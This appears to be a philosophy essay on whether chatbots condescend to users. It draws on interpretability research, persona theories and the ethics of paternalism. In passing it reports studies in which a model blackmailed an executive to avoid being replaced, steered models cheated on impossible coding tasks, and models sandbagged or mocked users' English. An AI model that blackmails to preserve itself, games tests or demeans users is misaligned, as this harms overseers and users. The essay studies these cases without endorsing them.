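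Suppose a model expects to get 7 answers right and gets 6. When it plays a layperson, it expects 4 but still gets 6. Its score is (4 − 6) − (7 − 6) = −3, so it has placed the layperson too low relative to itself. All three models had negative scores for laypeople and positive scores for experts. Llama and GPT-4o also placed the random person too low, while Claude's score for the random person was close to zero.

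These models evidently expect less of a layperson than of themselves, but the negative scores don't show that they are unfair to laypeople. "Accuracy as other" is the model's own accuracy while playing a layperson, and it hardly changed because the models kept using everything they knew. Real laypeople would do badly on many of these questions, some of which experts wrote to be difficult for people with doctorates, so a low expectation is accurate for them even though it is wrong for a model playing the role.

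Models tend to overrate their own answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that people about as accurate as the more advanced models were far less overconfident. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, cite studies in which models rated their own writing and judgments above those of other models. Neither finding covers how models rate users, and a model that was equally overconfident about itself and the user would have no sense of superiority.

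Models' statements about themselves may also reflect little self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave in various situations with what they did. When models were given only a description of the situation, their statements barely predicted their behavior (a correlation of 0.04). Showing them their own past behavior raised the correlation to 0.19, and showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The study concerned behavior in general, but the same may be true of ability. A model that rates itself above a layperson may only be repeating that AI systems know a lot.

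Models can rank themselves against people when a task requires it, but these experiments don't show that they make this comparison while answering a user's question.

A defender of the argument could weaken the third premise. If Tanesini is right that people can be arrogant without believing they are superior, perhaps a chatbot need only act as though its judgment about what the user can handle outranks the user's own. The model that skipped the Black–Scholes derivation offered to supply it on request, so the user could still decide. Claude 3 Opus's refusals gave Alexei no such choice. A simple test would be to have the early leaver reply, "I'd like the full explanation, please." If the chatbot immediately supplied everything, it would have underestimated the user but deferred to them. If it kept simplifying, or asked whether they were sure, it would be putting its own judgment above theirs,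 though a researcher would still need to rule out that it was merely continuing in the style it had begun.

### How to test for a functional attitude

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic developed a method for emotions that would suit this problem. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each one, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself or its synonyms. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion, h̄ₑ, and subtracted the average over all the emotions, h̄:

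vₑ = h̄ₑ − h̄

They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues vary. The result is a direction for the emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

They then checked that the vectors followed meaning and not just vocabulary. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the stated amount varied. The activations changed accordingly as the dose became dangerous.

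Steering provided the causal evidence. In a staged scenario, an AI system that is about to be replaced learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers steered the model toward "desperate" and fell to 0% when they steered it toward "calm". On impossible programming tasks, steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat far more often, sometimes without any sign of desperation in its writing. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and don't claim that the model feels anything.

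The researchers' list includes "contemptuous", "disdainful", "scornful" and "smug", but not "condescending". Measuring the first three could easily miss kindly condescension. One result for "loving" looks a little like humoring the user. When a user says that their paintings predict disasters, Claude normally gives reasons for doubt, but when the researchers steered it strongly toward "loving", it wrote that the user "might be painting with extraordinary intuition". Whether this was condescending depends on whether a low estimate of the user played any part, which the experiment didn't measure.

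To find a vector for condescension, researchers would need stories about people who talk down to others, including some who do so kindly, and matching stories in which someone uses equally simple words out of respect. Subtracting the model's average activations on the second set from those on the first should remove simplicity and leave condescension. Researchers would have to choose the stories carefully, since *Attention to Elderspeak* observes that practitioners may disagree about whether the same speech is warm or infantilizing.

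A counterpart to the Tylenol test could use the prompt "I studied chemistry for {X} years. Why does salt melt ice?" As X goes from one to nine, a reasonable estimate of what the user can follow should rise. A second template could keep the chemistry at nine years and vary only the user's income. If the condescension vector became more active for the poorer user, the model would be responding to something irrelevant to the question. The best place to measure this is just before the reply begins. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings there correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message.

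Researchers could then steer along the vector while leaving the message unchanged. If steering toward condescension removed the warning about −21 °C, added unearned praise and made the model slower to give more detail when asked, a single state would be producing the whole pattern. Steering away from condescension should undo all three changes. Steering in random directions would serve as a control, as it did for Holmov and colleagues.

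An active vector wouldn't be enough to show that the chatbot was condescending. The emotion vectors respond to any character's emotions, so a vector for condescension would presumably also respond to a user's complaint about a condescending boss. Emotion vectors also reflect what matters for the next few words and don't persist through a conversation, whereas a person who looks down on someone usually goes on doing so. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one. But they note that a model can look up earlier parts of a conversation when needed, so it may not have to keep such a state active. For condescension, the equivalent of persistence would be the vector becoming active again each time the same user asked something new.

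Their finding that Claude uses nearly unrelated directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and those of the other party suggests a way to test whether the model compares its own ability with the user's. If it represents ability in the same way, then while it writes a reply, researchers could separately change its estimate of its own ability, a, and its estimate of the user's, u. If the model only adapts to its reader, its treatment of the user should depend on u and stay the same when a changes. If the treatment depends on the gap, a − u, then raising a should have the same effect as lowering u by the same amount, and the model would talk down more to the same user simply because its estimate of its own ability was higher.

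## Whose attitude it would be

If a condescension vector became active while a chatbot answered the early school leaver, it would still be unclear whose condescension it was. A user who says "This chatbot looks down on me" could be complaining about the trained network, the current conversation, the Assistant character or the company behind the chatbot.

### The network

A network's weights are the same for every user, so they can't contain an opinion of this particular user, but they can contain a tendency to form low estimates of people who left school early. An employer can likewise be prejudiced against a group before any of its members apply. It would be reasonable to say that the network held a low opinion of the user if it had that tendency and formed the low estimate regardless of which character it was writing.

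In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the simulator, roughly the network plus the procedure that picks its tokens, from the characters it generates. A character can appear to have beliefs if the model plays it convincingly, but they consider it wrong to ascribe beliefs to the chatbot itself, because "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, a chatbot that replies condescendingly is playing a condescending character and is not condescending itself. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talking with a chatbot as make-believe, so a chatbot would have a low opinion of a user only within that fiction.

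Still, the network has to produce the character's opinions somehow. Andreas suggests that language models sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs and desires of a text's writer and of other people mentioned in it. While writing a reply, a network could therefore have one estimate of what the early leaver can follow and a separate representation of what the Assistant thinks the early leaver can follow. The two could differ, just as a novelist can know that a servant is clever while writing a master who thinks the servant is a fool. Deas and McKeown may have found such a difference in Llama, which tended to tell users that they were competent, although the competence readings from its activations were low for some of them.

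### The Assistant

Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. They describe a range of views about how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so any low opinion of the user would be the Assistant's. At the other, the network is an alien creature, or "shoggoth", that wears the Assistant as a mask, so the network could be contemptuous of the user even if the Assistant was respectful.

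The shoggoth view doesn't fit well with what models write outside a chat. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as part of a code file. If the network held settled opinions of its own, we might expect them to show in such settings.

A network might also have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch from playing Alice, who knows about them, to playing Bob, who wouldn't be lying because his knowledge ends in 2020.

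An answer about road salt could get worse in the same way. After a user writes "I left school at fifteen", the network might switch from a character who knows chemistry to a friendly neighbor who has never heard of the −21 °C limit. The neighbor wouldn't be withholding anything or thinking badly of anyone. Only the switch would depend on the user's schooling, and it might be just a learned association between kinds of users and kinds of characters. The Assistant would hold a low opinion of the user only if it knew about the limit and left it out because it thought the user couldn't follow it.

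Even then, the opinion might be fictional. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) distinguishes playing a persona, whose mental states are fictional, from realizing one, whose mental states are genuine. Some evidence that post-training moves models toward the latter comes from Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured how uncertain models were about the next token, using entropy:

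H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. The entropy H is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability and about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two tokens. Five models each read their own and the other four models' replies to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no such difference before post-training. When the researchers had the post-trained Llama write and read as various characters, such as a pirate, entropy was lowest when the default Assistant was both writer and reader.

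Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character toward enacting it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) similarly concludes that, to the extent that a model has a self, it is the Assistant. But Asvin G. and Lindsey also suggest that the model's familiarity with the Assistant from training contributes to the effect, and an actor who has played Hamlet a thousand times knows the next line unusually well without having become Hamlet. The Assistant is a special character for the network, but this doesn't settle whether its opinions are genuine.

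### One conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to "quasi-agents" tied to particular conversations. A system has a quasi-belief if its behavior makes sense when we treat it as having the belief, whether or not it really does. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers admits a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs; even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

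Chalmers rejects the view that the user is talking to a particular machine, because one machine can handle many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. He prefers the thread, a series of running copies of a model in which each copy receives the conversation so far from the previous one. A thread could have a low quasi-opinion of the user who left school early while other threads running on the same network had no opinion of this person. For the thread to have that quasi-opinion, the remark about school would have to keep affecting its answers many messages later, including answers on other subjects. Without a memory feature, the quasi-opinion would end with the conversation.

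Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that this lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Data centers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each process a different step of the same conversation, and only the written record connects the steps. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character is located in the exchange between the user and the model, which the record preserves whichever machine processes the next step. In one of their examples, a user tells the Assistant off for being condescending. If it is condescending again later, it apologizes profusely, so the earlier episode has changed how it behaves.

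Keeling and Street then argue that such characters have minds, because attributing mental states to them is the most efficient way to predict their behavior. They contrast chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, whereas two users can test their ideas about a chatbot against its replies. The argument depends on an interpretive account of belief, which they don't try to prove.

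Congdon objects that these quasi-beliefs are too easy to change. A prompt to act as a villain reverses them immediately, and a command to behave as a Python interpreter ends the helpful assistant persona mid-conversation. Congdon concludes that a state one sentence can reverse is better described as a prediction about the current context. Some of a model's apparent opinions may be more stable, though, and researchers can find out which by changing the persona.

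### Changing the persona and keeping the user

Researchers could send a model the same question from the user who left school early and from someone with a chemistry degree, and have it answer first as the default Assistant and then, using system prompts, as a gruff engineer, a doting grandmother or a pirate. If only the default Assistant omitted the −21 °C limit for the user who left school early, the low estimate of that user's competence would probably belong to the Assistant character. If every character omitted it, and a competence probe gave the same low reading each time, the estimate would belong to something in the model that the characters share.

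The estimate and the condescension might then belong to different entities. The engineer and the grandmother could rely on the same low estimate of the user's competence. If the engineer gave a short answer and the grandmother added "Don't you worry about the numbers, dear," only the grandmother would be condescending.

Akpinar and colleagues came close to this experiment with their instruction to act as an objective assistant. On one benchmark, it almost eliminated the loss of accuracy that irrelevant user descriptions caused in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The loss may therefore have depended on the character that was answering, but the word "objective" could also have worked as an instruction to ignore the description.

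Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) varied the persona more systematically in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, but they studied beliefs about the world rather than about a user. They had Llama 3.3 70B take on 15 personas from the past, including Charles Darwin. They then applied probes trained to tell true statements from false ones to false claims that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" transmits light. A system prompt made the model adopt the character's identity in every test, but this only slightly changed how its activations represented the truth of these claims. The character's false beliefs did score higher on the probes than other false claims on the same topics.

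If estimates of users behave like beliefs about the aether, a model playing a pirate would talk like a pirate but keep the same estimate of the early leaver.

More thorough training had a larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues presented one of the character's false beliefs as the model's own answer, then asked the model whether it was sure. A model fine-tuned on answers written in character defended the belief 14% of the time. A model trained with a fuller method, which uses a written constitution for the character, defended it 62% of the time. The fuller method also raised the truth readings by 0.12, compared with 0.05 for fine-tuning on answers alone, on a scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. Anthropic also uses a constitution to shape Claude. If the Assistant acquired a low opinion of some users during post-training, that opinion could therefore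 be more deeply held than those of a character the model plays for one conversation.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found that some kinds of belief are more stable than others in language models. They gave models questionnaires designed for people, with and without prompts such as "You are a philosopher." The prompts barely changed the models' answers about whether the world is good, safe or interesting, but had more effect on their answers to a broader survey on subjects such as authority and morality. A model's opinion of a user's ability could resemble either kind of belief.

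Even if the same low estimate appeared in every persona, it could still come from the Assistant rather than the network, because the Assistant's traits can carry over into other personas. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, a probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. Claude wrote that the coin had selected the probability problem in 88% of completions and the poisoning in 1%, even though it was completing the user's words and not the Assistant's. In many variants of this test, the same network before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Researchers could therefore repeat the persona experiment on a network without post-training, where a low estimate couldn't have come from the Assistant.

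### Copying the user's English

Claude 3 Opus's imitations of broken English are its clearest apparent expressions of contempt. Whether they do express contempt depends on which character the model was writing as. Marks and colleagues describe cases in which a chatbot stops writing as the Assistant. For example, a chatbot asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times may eventually drift into text that resembles its training data. If Claude similarly slipped into writing as Alexei, no one in the reply would have been mocking him.

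The network may instead have been writing a comic scene. Marks and colleagues allow that a network might simulate a whole story and its implied author, not just the Assistant. The mockery would then belong to that author, as a sitcom's jokes about villagers belong to its writers rather than the character who delivers them. It would still be aimed at people like Alexei, but it wouldn't be the Assistant's opinion of him.

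The activations could help distinguish these possibilities. Marks and colleagues report that Christina Lu and others found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. Steering a model away from that end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI. If the activations stayed near the Assistant's end while a model wrote in a user's broken English, the Assistant was probably speaking, though it might have been trying clumsily to fit in rather than mocking the user. If they moved far from that end, the model had probably slipped into another voice. Anyone can run this test on Llama 3-8B, which called itself "a simple fella from Memphis", but only Anthropic can run it on Claude 3 Opus.

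### The people behind the reply

Sometimes a low opinion of the user in a chatbot's reply clearly belongs to a person. If a bank's system prompt says that its customers are easily confused by numbers, and the chatbot therefore leaves the interest rate out of an answer, the opinion belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. If a developer told its raters to give lower scores to replies that included figures when the user seemed uneducated, the opinion would be the developer's.

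On a more general argument, the judgment belongs to people even when nobody has written it down. Everything a network has learned about early school leavers comes from human writing, human ratings and the choices of its designers. If a dictionary defines a group of people with an insult, we blame its editors and not the paper. Similarly, a chatbot's low estimate of a user could be a prejudice that the writers of its training text held and that its raters failed to correct or even rewarded.

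Post-training can change the outlook that a model expresses. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave one of their questionnaires to Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training, which included a reward model trained on human preferences. The model's answers about whether the world is good and safe were within the normal human range before post-training, but afterward they were significantly bleaker and fell below that range. This doesn't show that Meta's raters were gloomy or that anyone at Meta wanted a gloomy model, because the change could be a side effect of rewarding something else, such as caution.

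A low estimate of some users could arise in the same way, without anyone having formed a view of them. Suppose raters judge replies to their own questions. Those who ask in everyday words usually want a quick answer and choose the shorter reply, while those who ask in technical language choose the longer one. Every rater is right about what they need, and none of them thinks that anyone is slow. But a reward model trained on their choices learns to favor short replies to plain questions, so the early leaver is never told about −21 °C. The designers may never have considered the case, and the people who wrote the training text had never heard of this user.

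People can be prejudiced against someone they have never heard of. An author who wrote that villagers are stupid had an opinion that covers Alexei, and if that sentence and thousands like it shaped Claude's replies, part of the judgment belonged to the people who wrote them. But it is hard to trace a reply to such sentences, and they would be mixed with sentences by people who respected villagers or were writing satire. The network may have combined all of these into an estimate that none of the writers would accept.

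If a developer learns from testing that its chatbot gives early school leavers poorer answers and releases it anyway, the developer can no longer say that it never considered those users. The release would still not show that the developer thinks they are less able, because it may have decided that the problem wasn't worth the cost of fixing.

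## Whether disrespect requires that the system hold an attitude

Suppose that neither the network, nor the Assistant, nor anyone at the company had a low opinion of the user who mentioned leaving school at fifteen. The answer about road salt still left out the −21 °C limit because of that mention. If disrespect requires an attitude, we can't tell from the answer alone whether this was disrespectful, and would have to know what was going on in the activations. If an act can be disrespectful because of what it conveys, a system with no attitudes could disrespect someone.

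Philosophers have debated whether disrespect requires an attitude mostly in connection with paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice, or choosing for them, for their own good. A chatbot that left out a figure to spare the user some effort would be a mild case. The theories are about people and governments, so applying them to chatbots requires further argument.

### A low opinion of the other person

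On one common account, paternalism is disrespectful because of what the paternalist thinks. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, quotes a definition from the political philosopher Jonathan Quong that has two conditions. A acts paternalistically toward B if:

1. A tries to improve B's welfare, interests or values in some decision that B faces.
2. A's motive is a negative judgment about B's ability to handle that decision well.

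Quong thinks that treating adults as if they couldn't pursue their own good diminishes their moral status. Often it also implies that the person treating them this way ranks above them.

Seana Shiffrin's account also focuses on motive but covers more cases. For Shiffrin, the insult is that A takes over something that is properly B's to decide, because A thinks A's own judgment is better. A needn't be trying to help B. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a philosopher in the audience at a talk is asking a good question badly, so another philosopher cuts in and asks it properly. This would still be paternalism even if the second philosopher cared only about hearing the answer.

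If either account is right, a chatbot without attitudes can't be paternalistic, however much its answers leave out. A chatbot with functional attitudes could be, but only if an internal state representing the user as unable to handle the full answer caused it to give a shorter one. Deas and McKeown's competence readings may reflect such a state, but nobody has shown that the state they reflect shortens answers.

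Fox objects that a judgment can't be the whole motive. Believing that the Earth is round affects how you sail to India only if you want to get there. Similarly, believing that a questioner is hopeless makes you interrupt only if you also want something, such as to end the questioner's embarrassment or to hear the question answered. Fox thinks only the first motive is paternalistic, because a paternalist acts for the other person's sake.

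A chatbot could also use a low estimate of a user for different ends. Perhaps it simplifies because post-training gave it something like an aim of helping, and it estimates that the user would struggle with a more complex answer. Or perhaps it repeats a common misconception because people like this user tend to rate such answers highly, as in Perez and colleagues' explanation of sandbagging. On Fox's account, only the first could be paternalism. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to look for the aim as well as the estimate, perhaps with questions where the most helpful answer isn't the one the user would rate highest.

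Fox also denies that paternalism is insulting in any special way, relying on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. We owe recognition respect to everyone as a person, while people earn appraisal respect by being good at something. Serena Williams deserves more appraisal respect for her tennis than most of us do, but no more recognition respect. A burglar who takes your television fails to show you recognition respect, and so does a friend who takes over your decisions. But the friend cares about you, which Fox thinks makes the insult milder and partly excuses the friend.

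A system with no attitudes couldn't have this excuse, because it wouldn't care about the user. A system with functional attitudes might, but a friendly tone would be poor evidence of concern, since a model can write warmly for many reasons. The concern would have to affect what the chatbot tells the user, for example by making it add the temperature limit when the user mentioned living somewhere very cold.

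### What the answer conveys

Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), argues that the insult lies in what an act expresses and not in its motive, partly because motives don't generally determine whether an act is permissible. In an example from Judith Thomson, Alfred wants to kill his sick wife and buys what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure for her illness. Alfred is a terrible husband, but it is certainly permissible for him to give her the cure.

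People can also insult someone without meaning to, and Cornell thinks they can be paternalistic in the same way. A park ranger puts up a sign forbidding climbing on some rocks to protect rare lichens. The ranger never thought about the climbers, but there have been accidents there, and the climbers reasonably take the sign to mean that they can't look after themselves. Cornell considers the sign paternalistic even though the ranger's intentions weren't.

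On Cornell's account, A's act is paternalistic toward B if it benefits B and implicitly expresses the claim that A knows better than B what will benefit B. The act is wrong to the extent that expressing this claim is insulting. The claim's truth is not a complete defense, since a stranger who tells you that you dress badly may be right and still insult you. But people should also have some humility about their own judgment, so Cornell wouldn't object to a spouse who occasionally insists that you eat vegetables. An act is insulting when it implies that someone's judgment is worse in general, or when it singles out a group that others already look down on.

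On this theory, a chatbot could disrespect the early leaver without having any attitudes, and functional attitudes would make no direct difference. We would need to know what its answer conveys to a reasonable reader. Cornell holds that this depends on which justifications for the act are available. A friend's failure to call back may look like a lack of interest until you learn that the friend was having wisdom teeth out. Plain questions usually call for short answers, so a short answer to a plain question about salt has an obvious innocent justification, and the early leaver would have little reason to take offense. Claude 3 Opus's remark to Alexei about "your small village" has no such justification, so it would be an insult even if the model was only continuing a pattern in its training text.

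The same answer could also come to convey something different. If newspapers reported that a chatbot leaves things out for people who mention having little schooling, the early leaver could reasonably read the same two sentences about salt as a comment on their abilities. This result is strange as a finding about the chatbot itself, but less so as a finding about how it treats people.

### Insults that nobody sees and insults that nobody means

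The philosopher Jonathan Turner thinks this dependence on context counts against the theory. In *On the expressive theory of paternalism* (2023), Turner imagines a government with a long record of leaving people alone. Its ministers come to believe that smokers can't be trusted with their own health, so they restrict smoking and pretend the aim is to protect other people. Everyone believes them because of the government's record. The law therefore doesn't express the idea that the government knows better, so on the expressive theory it isn't paternalistic. Turner finds this implausible because it means paternalism can never be secret.

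Chatbots make secret paternalism easy because users normally see only one version of an answer. The blind user who asked about the Higgs boson could not know that a fuller explanation existed. If the model simplified its answer because it judged that blind people can't follow physics, that would seem clearly disrespectful. But if the answer read naturally, it would express nothing insulting. Cornell's theory therefore explains the disrespect in a patronizing tone better than the disrespect in leaving content out.

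Turner's other main objection concerns public relations. Over several decades, a government might persuade its citizens that looking after them is a form of respect. Its policies and motives would stay the same, but they would no longer convey an insult, so the wrong of paternalism would have disappeared. A company could try something similar by advertising its chatbot as one that "meets you where you are". If this worked, the early leaver would take the simplified answer as a kindness, even though it would still lack the temperature limit.

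Turner distinguishes two senses of "express" to explain why we nevertheless care about what an act expresses. Slamming down a book expresses anger by revealing actual anger, which Turner calls factive expression. Flying a Confederate flag expresses an insult whatever the person flying it thinks. Turner suggests that when we find paternalism insulting, our reaction is "Is that how you think of me?!" If we know that nobody thinks of us that way, we should usually not be very concerned.

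If Turner is right, an apparent insult from a chatbot with no attitudes matters much less than the same words from a person. But Turner accepts that an insult can be serious in itself, as with the slogans used against persecuted minorities, and that it can encourage other people to think the same way. A chatbot that mocked the English of thousands of users could have that effect without meaning anything by it. If a chatbot has functional attitudes, we would need to ask whether the reply reveals one of them, and steering along a condescension vector could help to answer that.

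Turner thinks the main objection to paternalism is the loss of autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. In one of Cornell's examples, a husband turns up at his wife's office and insists on taking her sailing for the weekend. In another, a husband quietly hides his wife's work phone, rearranges her office and fails to pass on messages, so that she will work less. Cornell considers the second husband worse because his behavior expresses a general lack of respect. Turner agrees that he is worse, but mainly because he interferes with so many of her choices. How much an interference reduces autonomy depends on its force, how many choices it affects and how valuable the lost options were.

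All three can be high even when the interfering system has no attitudes. One missing temperature limit hardly matters, but someone who gets a less complete answer each time they ask the same chatbot about rent, medicines or a child's school may lose a good deal of control over their life. They can't easily resist, because they don't know what they are missing.

### General laws and personal answers

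Even if a chatbot does judge its users, acting on the judgment may not be disrespectful. *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner 2024) disputes Quong's claim that paternalism denies people's equal moral status. Quong's argument assumes that a negative judgment about someone's rationality or willpower denies or diminishes their moral status. Turner rejects this premise because equal moral status doesn't depend on ability. Two people can deserve equal moral consideration even if one makes better decisions, so a well-founded judgment that someone decides badly doesn't lower their moral status.

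Such a judgment can damage our social status, which is how other people regard us. If a policy marks out some people as needing help, their neighbors may look down on them. This harm is real, but it depends on people's attitudes and is not part of paternalism itself.

Turner also separates two comparisons. Someone may think "I can decide what is good for you better than you can", or "I run my life better than you run yours". Only the second implies superiority, and a state in the abstract can't make it, because it has no life to run. Turner writes, "The state doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts." A chatbot has no such life either, so the argument rules out one way in which it might place itself above its users. But it could still represent itself as better at chemistry than the user, as some models seem to do when they play a layperson in a quiz.

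The officials who make a state's laws, by contrast, are people, and they may well hold citizens in contempt. Turner says that governments must therefore show that they don't think they are better than the people they govern. The same could apply to a chatbot's developers.

Much of Turner's defense concerns general laws. Quong thinks that a friend who offers you $50 to visit a park shows more respect than a state that subsidizes park visits for everyone, since the friend knows you and the state treats everybody alike. Turner thinks the state shows more respect, and imagines two letters. In one, an anonymous busybody sends you a free park ticket and explains that they are posting tickets through doors at random because people in general don't appreciate nature. This is merely odd. In the other, the writer says that you are one of several acquaintances who fail to appreciate nature, and includes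 enough detail to prove that they know you. The second letter is much more objectionable, even though its writer acted on better information.

A seatbelt law can be defended on the ground that it makes no judgment about anyone in particular. The same would be true of a chatbot that wrote every answer at the same level. But a chatbot that simplifies its answers because a user said they left school early comes closer to judging that user, so the defense doesn't cover it.

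The comparison with the second letter isn't perfect. Turner gives two reasons for keeping a distance. The first is that other people may learn of the judgment and think less of you. In a private chat, nobody else need find out, unless an employer or a teacher can read the log. The second is that it is unpleasant to face the opinion of someone who knows you. A chatbot may have no opinions, and if it has functional ones, the user may never notice them. The early leaver may therefore be spared the discomfort of the second letter, but only because the judgment stays hidden, which is unlikely to reassure someone worried about secret paternalism.

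Turner thinks that mutual understanding, rather than information, can make paternalism between friends acceptable. People tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, which might make a chatbot seem like a friend, but a memory full of facts about the user would give it only the information. Bengtson and Midtgaard go further in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, arguing that neither what intimates know about each other nor what their actions express can justify a more lenient view of paternalism between them. If they are right, knowing the user better wouldn't make a chatbot's paternalism easier to justify, even if the chatbot were a friend.

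Developers could reply that the chatbot does follow a general rule, such as "use simpler explanations for anyone who mentions leaving school early". But this rule applies to a group that people already look down on, and Turner concedes that a policy loses the advantage of generality when people associate it with a certain kind of person. Cornell makes a similar point about American welfare reform in the 1990s. The government often encourages people to work, but many critics found it insulting that it attached work requirements to help for the poor and not to the tax breaks that richer people receive.

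Targeting can also slight the people it leaves out. *Paternalistic Discrimination* argues that policies such as health measures that apply only to poor citizens can, in certain cases, show a lack of respect for the moral worth of people they don't target. If a chatbot warned only early school leavers that road salt can hurt a dog's paws, a chemist who wasn't warned might ask why their dog mattered less.

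A chatbot could keep most of the advantages of a general rule by giving everyone a short answer that includes the temperature limit, then offering to explain the chemistry. It would not have to guess what the early leaver can follow. But some users would have to ask twice, and they would lose the benefit that participants in Park and colleagues' experiment got from answers matched to their expertise.

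### Wronging someone by what one believes

So far, the possible wrong has been in an action. Some philosophers think that a belief can be enough. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder call this doxastic wronging, which means wronging a person by what one believes about them, whether or not one acts on the belief or lets the person know. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, report one of their arguments:

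1. A owes B an apology if and only if A has morally wronged B.
2. People who form prejudiced or hurtful beliefs about others owe them an apology, even if they never express the beliefs or act on them.
3. Therefore, people can wrong others just by believing things about them.

The argument is valid, so critics have to reject one of its premises. The second premise rests on an intuition that not everyone shares. If you privately assumed a new colleague was stupid and soon found out otherwise, you might feel you ought to apologize. Or you might think you had merely made a mistake, and that apologizing would only hurt your colleague's feelings.

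David Enoch denies that beliefs can wrong people in this way. Fox reports that Enoch, in earlier work on paternalism, argued that we aren't morally entitled to demand that others think well of us, because they should base their beliefs on evidence. We may sometimes have reason not to act on a belief about someone's shortcomings, but then the action is what's wrong. Enoch and Levi Spectre reject doxastic wronging altogether, as does Christine Bratu. Anyone who takes this side can still criticize prejudiced beliefs as unsupported by the evidence or likely to lead to bad treatment.

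As an alternative, Crawford considers the principles behind an inference rather than the resulting belief. Two people could both conclude that the early leaver probably knows little chemistry. One might reason that most people who leave school at fifteen haven't studied it, and be ready to learn that this person has. The other might reason that people like that never know anything. Only the second relies on a principle that the early leaver has cause to object to.

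Ma and Valton, an ethicist and a machine learning scientist, suggest that AI systems might also wrong people by what they believe about them. They take a broadly dispositional view of belief, but they think most of what they say would also apply to "belief-like states" if it is too generous to credit current AI with beliefs. They mainly discuss predictions about individuals, such as how likely someone is to default on a loan.

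Their main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanors, a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted one, got a 3. Ma and Valton disagree about this case. One of them finds it very intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden, but the other doesn't if nobody ever acted on the score or made it known.

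That disagreement matters more for chatbots. A risk score is a statement that someone can read and challenge, whereas a chatbot's estimate of a user may exist only in its activations. If such estimates can wrong people, a model could wrong thousands of users in a day while giving all of them excellent answers. Those who find this absurd have a reason to reject doxastic wronging by AI, and perhaps by people too. Others may accept the conclusion and say that most of these wrongs are trivial.

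The argument about apologies is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a person. Chatbots often apologize, but a chatbot can owe an apology only if it can have obligations, and a system could meet Ma and Valton's functional definition of belief without being able to have any.

### An accurate guess about one user

An inference that is accurate but only statistical is a harder case than a prejudiced belief. Suppose that 30% of people who left school at fifteen could follow an answer about dissolved ions, and that the model gives one such user a 30% chance of following it. The estimate is accurate for the group, but this user could follow the answer.

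On Enoch's view, the estimate wrongs nobody, because it fits the evidence. Basu and Schroeder's claim is harder to apply. The estimate isn't obviously prejudiced, but it might well hurt the user to learn of it. To apply the view based on principles, we need to know what the model does next. If the user then shows some understanding of the chemistry, a model whose principle is to rely on the average until it learns more would raise its estimate. A model that kept the estimate at 30% would be treating the user as nothing more than an early school leaver. We couldn't tell the two models apart from the original estimate alone.

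We can also ask what the estimate justifies. Let p be the probability that the user can follow some detail, b the benefit if they can, and c the cost in time or confusion if they can't. Including the detail is worthwhile on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

Suppose the benefit and the burden of explaining the ions are equal. The threshold is then 0.5, and an estimate of 0.3 is a fair reason to leave the ions out. The −21 °C limit takes no chemistry to understand, so p should be close to 1. Even if the model wrongly applied its estimate of 0.3 here, the limit would still belong in the answer. It adds only one sentence, and if the benefit is 20 times the burden, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05.

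If the model still leaves out the limit, it has misused the estimate, and we can say so without deciding whether the estimate was a belief. Averages also aren't all that matters, because the 300 users who could have followed the explanation about ions lose something each time the chatbot leaves it out. The chatbot could avoid most of that loss by asking users whether they want the chemistry.

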